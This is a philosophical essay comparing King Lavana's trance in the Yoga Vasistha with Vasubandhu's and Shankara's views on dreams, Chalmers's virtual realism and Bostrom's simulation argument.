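Vasubandhu, a Buddhist philosopher of the fourth or fifth century, holds that there are only mental appearances and no outer objects. In his *Twenty Verses* (translated by Silk, 2016, in *Materials Toward the Study of Vasubandhu's Viṁśikā (I)*), an opponent asks why, if nothing outside us causes our experience, we see a thing only at a particular place and time. The opponent also asks why everyone present sees it, and why real food satisfies hunger when dream food does not.

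Vasubandhu answers with examples. A dreamer sees a village or a grove at a particular place and time, although neither is there. A wet dream has a physical effect without any partner. Hungry ghosts, beings reborn in misery, all see the same river of pus because their past deeds are producing the same result. The inmates of the Buddhist hells all see the guards who torture them, but the guards cannot be real beings, since real guards could not bear the burning iron floor themselves. The opponent suggests that the inmates' deeds might produce guards made of matter. Vasubandhu replies that those deeds left traces in the inmates' minds, so there is no reason to look for the result anywhere else.

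Vasubandhu adds that minds influence one another directly, so one person's experience can change another's with no object in between. This explains shared experience more fully than Vasistha does when he suggests that Lavana and the villagers shared a vision. But Vasubandhu's examples will not persuade anyone who doubts that there are hells, and at best they show that people could share experiences without external objects. To show that there are no such objects, he argues that atoms are impossible. If an atom touches six others, one on each side, it has six parts, so it is not an atom. If it has no parts, all seven are in the same place, and a heap of atoms is no bigger than one.

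The opponent then asks why, if waking is like dreaming, we do not all notice that waking objects are unreal. Vasubandhu replies that nobody notices this in a dream until he wakes up. He thinks ordinary people are still asleep and that only religious insight will wake them. But he holds that deeds in a dream do not have the same consequences as deeds done awake, because sloth overpowers the dreaming mind. Vasistha goes further than Vasubandhu and counts Lavana's imagined sacrifice as a real one.

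In *Vedanta Sutras*, Shankara attacks the Buddhist comparison of waking with dreams. His main point is that waking contradicts dreams. A man who dreams of meeting a great man realises when he wakes that no meeting took place. Ordinary experience corrects a magic illusion in the same way, but Shankara says that no state ever corrects our experience of something like a post. He also thinks that dreaming is a kind of remembering, and that everyone can tell remembering an absent son from seeing him. He adds that waking experience could resemble dreaming in other ways and still have objects, just as fire shares some attributes with water and is still hot.

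Lavana's experience is both a trance and a magic illusion, so waking ought to correct it. At first it does, but he later finds much of what he saw in a real village. Shankara could reply that waking still corrects Lavana's belief that he had lived there. Shankara's claim that dreams are a form of memory is harder to defend, because Lavana had apparently never been to the village. Descartes's comparison of dreams to paintings has a similar problem. A painter can compose a siren from things he has seen, but this doesn't explain how Lavana could see particular people before he met them.

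The story does not count against Shankara's claim that nothing corrects waking experience. In the forest Lavana forgot his palace, but he never discovered that it did not exist. Vasubandhu would reply that Shankara has not woken up yet. This reply has some force, because Shankara's own school teaches that Brahman alone is ultimately real. Shankara is probably best read as saying that waking objects count as real for ordinary purposes and dream objects do not.

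### What Vasistha claims to know

Vasistha claims to know that neither the dream nor waking life is ultimately real, whereas a skeptic says that we cannot tell whether we are dreaming or awake. He uses Lavana to make his point in verse 50 of chapter 110. In Valmiki's Sanskrit, the world is mind and mere thinking, as being an outcaste was for Lavana. Mitra's translation narrows this to a claim about personal identity, that we believe ourselves to be "so and so" as the king believed himself to be a Chandala.

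A skeptic has less to prove than Vasistha, who makes a claim about everything there is. One trance cannot establish that claim, but the skeptic needs only a possibility that we cannot rule out, and Lavana's trance may be enough to suggest one. The skeptic can also ask how Vasistha knows that his own insight is not part of a dream.

The doubt also serves different purposes. The Pyrrhonists, a group of ancient skeptics, contrasted dreams with waking to suspend judgment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, while Descartes hoped to find something certain. In Mitra's chapter 121, Vasistha tells Rama to remain in a quiet state that is neither waking, dreaming nor sleeping.

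In *Reality+*, David Chalmers (2022) restates Descartes's argument in terms of virtual worlds: we do not know that we are not in one, and nothing in a virtual world is real, so we do not know that anything is real. Chalmers accepts that we might be in a virtual world but denies that its objects would be unreal, because he thinks a virtual table is a real object made of bits. Vasistha also denies that the palace is more real than the village, but unlike Chalmers, he treats ordinary things as no more real than dreams.

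## Lavana and Bostrom's simulation argument

A skeptic needs Lavana's trance only to be possible. The simulation argument needs more, because it depends on how many people live in artificial worlds. Nick Bostrom, in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), argues that at least one of three propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our level survive to a "posthuman" stage, when they would have most of the technology that physical laws allow.
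2. Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor-simulations, which are detailed simulations of their own past with conscious people in them.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a computer simulation.

Bostrom thinks that if the third proposition is true, we almost certainly live in a simulation. People often say he believes the simulation hypothesis, the claim that we do live in one, but he argues only that one of the three propositions must be true. In 2003 he suggested dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among them.

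### From a fraction to a probability

The argument assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious. Bostrom needs only the claim that copying the computations of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to single synapses, would be sufficient. This is weaker than the claim that any program that behaves like a person would have experiences, which he does not make. He takes the weaker claim for granted but admits that it can be disputed.

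He also argues that posthumans would have plenty of computing power. They would only have to simulate enough of the universe to stop the people inside from noticing anything odd, so most of the computation would go into simulating brains. He estimates that simulating all the human minds in history would take $10^{33}$ to $10^{36}$ operations. His inputs, a hundred billion people living fifty years each at $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second, come to about ten times as much. But a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about $10^{42}$ operations every second, far more than either figure, so the error does not undermine his argument.

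Suppose that a fraction $f_P$ of civilizations reach the posthuman stage, that a fraction $f_I$ of those are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and that each interested civilization runs $N_I$ of them on average. If a simulation contains as many people as a civilization has before it becomes posthuman, the fraction of people who live in simulations is

$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P \, f_I \, N_I}{f_P \, f_I \, N_I + 1}$$

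For example, if 1% of civilizations reach the posthuman stage, 10% of those run ancestor-simulations, and each of these runs a million on average, there are 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 simulated histories for every original one. The simulated fraction is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. At a million simulations each, the fraction would drop to half only if one civilization in a million both reached the posthuman stage and ran them.

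Chalmers is broadly sympathetic to the argument, but in his *Online Appendices for Reality+* he points out that the formula omits some people. Posthumans might build robots with experiences like ours, or re-enact human history with living people on other planets. If there were enough of these robots and people, most people like us would live outside simulations even if the first two propositions were false. Chalmers would also add to Bostrom's list the possibility that conscious simulations cannot exist.

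The formula gives the fraction of all observers who live in simulations, and Bostrom needs a further principle to apply it to any one of us. He says that if you know that a fraction x of people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and nothing you know makes your own experiences more or less likely to be simulated than anyone else's, your credence that you live in one should be x. He compares this to a stretch of junk DNA that x% of people carry and that has no noticeable effects. Until you are tested, you should be x% confident that you carry it, even though everyone's life is different.

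The philosopher Brian Weatherson objects that we may have evidence unavailable to simulated people. On some theories of evidence, a woman who sees a wooden desk has the desk itself as evidence, not just her visual experience. Her simulated counterpart has the same experience but no wooden desk. So even if most people with her experiences live in simulations, most people with her evidence do not, and she can be confident that she is not simulated.

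Chalmers replies with a case in which a reliable authority tells you that half the people in the world, chosen at random, have just taken a drug that makes them hallucinate normal surroundings. You seem to see a cat. Even if you have not taken the drug and the cat is there, you should be only 50% confident that you are seeing it. The cat may be evidence, but what you have learned about the drug outweighs it. Most philosophers who accept Weatherson's kind of evidence already allow that other information can defeat it.

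This reply seems right, but it works only for someone who knows the fraction. Back on his throne, Lavana could say that he really sees his court, whereas in the forest he only seemed to see a village. He could no longer rely on that claim if he learned that nine in ten kings who seem to see a court are in a trance, but nobody in the poem tells him any such fraction.

For the same reason, Bostrom denies that his argument is a version of Descartes's evil demon, an imagined deceiver who might be tricking us about everything. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he says that he starts by assuming the world is much as we believe it to be, and that what we know about computers and physics then gives us a reason to accept that one of the three propositions is true. If there were a few brains in vats somewhere in the universe, we could not be quite certain that we weren't among them, but he thinks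 this would give us no ground for serious doubt. Unlike Descartes's demon, which makes us less sure of what we believed, his argument is meant to make us more confident in a particular either/or claim about the world.

One objection is that if we are in a simulation, we cannot trust what we know about computers. Bostrom answers that in that case the third proposition, that almost everyone lives in a simulation, is true anyway. This is a little hasty, since our being in a simulation would not show that almost everyone else is in one.

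### Narada, maya and virtual worlds

Few writers, if any, have compared Lavana himself with Bostrom's simulations. The closest comparison concerns the sage Narada, who boasts to the god Vishnu that he has conquered illusion. As Chalmers tells the story, Narada wakes up as a woman named Sushila and remembers nothing of his earlier life. She marries a king and has eight sons and many grandsons, but an enemy attacks and kills them all. While she grieves, Vishnu appears and asks why she is so sad, since "this is just an illusion". Narada is then back in his own body, a moment after the conversation began. He concludes that his whole life is an illusion too.

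Chalmers likens Sushila's life to life in a virtual world, with Vishnu as the simulator. Unlike Vishnu, he thinks that Narada really lived a long life as Sushila. He says the same about Morty, a boy in the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, who wears a virtual reality helmet for a moment and in that time lives for fifty-five years as a man named Roy.

Judging by what Chalmers says about Narada, he would probably say that Lavana's outcaste life really happened too. Lavana's case is harder in one respect, because if he saw another king's life, as in Venkatesananda's version, that life happened to somebody else.

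Both stories also lack a computer. Chalmers's virtual table is made of bits, but Narada's sons and Lavana's hut are not. Chalmers has five tests of reality, which Vaidya lists in *A Śaṅkaran Engagement with David Chalmers on Reality and Consciousness* (2026): a thing exists, has causal power, does not depend on the mind, is not an illusion, and is genuine. A video game character passes the third test because it depends on the game and not on the player's mind, but a hut that exists only in Lavana's mind fails it. The hut could still be real, since Chalmers does not insist on all five, but the argument for virtual tables does not apply to it unchanged.

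Vaidya adds a sixth test of reality on Shankara's behalf, permanence. Clay outlasts the pots made from it, so it is more real than they are, and pure consciousness outlasts everything. By this test an ordinary cup and a virtual one are equally real, and both are less real than consciousness. Vaidya has elsewhere read Shankara as saying that everything except consciousness is an illusion, but adopts the milder reading here because it allows a more fruitful comparison with Chalmers. Like Vasistha, the milder reading would give Lavana's palace and village the same status, but it would leave them some reality.

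Kenneth Rose also compares simulation with maya, which he describes in *The Reality of Illusion* (2026) as both the divine power that creates the world and the spell that hides the divine from us. He thinks our own simulations, from dreams to video games, have the same double character because we make them and then forget that we did. But he misstates Bostrom when he says that the simulation argument would be false if every species died out before it could build simulations. The first of Bostrom's propositions would then be true, and the argument requires only that at least one of them be true. The extinctions would instead count against the simulation hypothesis.

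Indica Today's *A Hindu View of The Simulation Hypothesis* comes closer to Lavana's story because it mentions the Yoga Vasistha's tales of worlds within worlds. It says these tales anticipate much of the simulation hypothesis but are meant to loosen our attachment to the world. Its main objection to Bostrom is that he derives consciousness from computation, whereas in Advaita Vedanta computers, like everything else, appear within consciousness.

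This is a real disagreement, but Bostrom's argument may still hold. It requires simulated people to have experiences, but the number of such people is the same whether the computer produces those experiences or a consciousness that already existed appears as those people. If that consciousness can appear as a king and his courtiers, an Advaitin would have to explain why it could not appear as simulated people.

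A better objection in the essay comes from Nyaya, the Indian school of logic. We can infer fire from smoke because we have seen the two together, but nobody has seen a simulation with conscious people in it. Bostrom would have to answer that the case for conscious computers rests on what brains do, which he took for granted.

### The trance as a simulation

In his essay at Embodied Philosophy, Chapple writes that reality in the Yoga Vasistha is "always virtual", meaning that nothing in it stays fixed. Lavana's trance is also virtual in a sense closer to Bostrom's, because Indra arranges it as a penalty for the imagined sacrifice.

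Bostrom compares simulators to gods because they would have made our world, could watch everything in it, and could break its physical laws. They might also reward or punish us for how we behave. But they would be natural beings who obey the laws of their own world, and his argument does not depend on their other motives, so long as enough of them want to run simulations. Lavana is punished inside the trance for something he did outside it, whereas Bostrom's simulators would judge people for what they did inside the simulation.

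A computer could easily run the trance at the required speed. Sixty years in two hours is a ratio of about 263,000 to 1, or 329,000 to 1 if the trance lasted exactly two muhurtas. Bostrom's planet-sized computer could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in one second with a tiny part of its power. Simulated people would not notice the speed, because their minds would run as fast as their surroundings. Lavana, with one ordinary brain, would have to skip most of the years. Bostrom suggests something similar, that simulators might leave out parts of people's lives and give them false memories of the missing time.

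Lavana also forgets that he was ever a king, and Narada forgets his earlier life at once. The people in an ancestor-simulation have no earlier life outside it to forget. Bostrom mentions this difference when he argues that a convincing simulation is possible. Dreams fool us even though we have plenty of experience of being awake, so it should be easier to fool someone who has known only the simulation. If anyone did notice something wrong, the simulators could edit out the memory.

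Throughout the dream, Lavana's body remains on his throne, where his courtiers can see it. He resembles Neo in this respect, the hero of the film *The Matrix*, whose brain is connected to a bank of computers while he believes he is leading an ordinary life. Bostrom's simulated people have no bodies outside the simulation, so they cannot wake up as Lavana does, though their simulators might move them to another simulation or bring them into the simulators' own world. If Lavana were wholly simulated, he would have no body on a throne to wake up in, and he might cease to exist when he died on the pyre.

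The villagers fit the comparison least well. If a computer was producing the village, the village should have disappeared when the program stopped, unless it also existed somewhere else. An ancestor-simulation would allow for this, because it copies people who really lived. A man who left one might find the originals or their descendants, who would confirm much of what he remembered. This is fairly close to Venkatesananda's version. But the old woman Lavana meets in the hills would then be the original of the mother-in-law he knew, not the same woman.

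Alternatively, the court and the village might both be part of one large simulation. The simulators could have given Lavana his memories and then edited the villagers' memories to match. This would explain everything in the story, but like Vasistha's appeal to avidya, it would have worked equally well if Lavana had found only an empty forest. Bostrom thinks that even if we do live in a simulation, reports of glitches in reality are more likely to come from hallucination, faulty memory or fraud, and he would presumably suspect the same of Lavana's story.

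### Stacked worlds and what they rest on

Simulated people might become posthuman and run their own simulations. Bostrom compares this to a virtual machine running inside another virtual machine. A virtual machine is a computer that exists only as a program on another computer. If we ever run ancestor-simulations ourselves, he says, we will have strong evidence against the first two propositions and have to conclude that we are simulated. We should then suspect that our simulators are simulated too.

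In this picture, each added world makes more work for a physical computer at the base level. Bostrom finds it somewhat obscure whether there has to be a base level, but if there is one, its computers must do the computing for every world above them. The people who run those computers may therefore shut a simulation down when its inhabitants start building too many of their own. In the FAQ, Bostrom suggests that most civilizations may be simulated and never run simulations of their own.

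Vasistha does not have to consider computing power. In Venkatesananda's version, Rama asks how this enormous universe can exist in the mind, and Vasistha says that it is like King Lavana's hallucinations. The forest Lavana saw took up no room in the hall, and nothing in Vasistha's answer limits the number of worlds a mind can hold. Vasistha recognizes only consciousness as a base level, so the court is not a base level for the village.

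The Indica essay counts this as an advantage. If simulators need simulators, the series either goes on forever or stops at a world we arbitrarily declare real, whereas in Advaita all the worlds are equally appearances and there is no series to end. But Advaita also stops somewhere, at a consciousness that depends on nothing else, and Bostrom could likewise stop at a physical world. Both sides need a reason for where they stop, and the possibility of an endless series does not favor either.

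### One king and no count

The story cannot support Bostrom's third proposition, because it contains no information about the number of observers. Bostrom's argument depends on how many civilizations survive, how many of those run simulations, and how many simulations each one runs. The poem describes one magician putting one king into one trance. Even if the story were true, we could not learn from it how many other people were in trances at the time, or whether the magician ever induced another.

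The result is stranger if we count years instead of people. If Lavana had ruled for less than sixty years, he spent most of his remembered life in a trance that lasted one morning or afternoon. Someone who knew this, but not which moment of Lavana's life was now passing, might reasonably bet that he was in the forest. Compressing time can therefore serve part of the purpose that large numbers of simulations serve in Bostrom's argument. But this bet concerns only Lavana and assumes that he lived through all sixty years. Also, Bostrom's principle applies to people, not moments.

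Vasistha teaches that waking life is a dream for everyone. If he is right, the fraction of people who are dreaming is 1, and each of us can deduce that we are dreaming without a principle of indifference. But he did not get this figure by counting, it is not the fraction of people who live in computer simulations, and it would be the same if Lavana had never existed.
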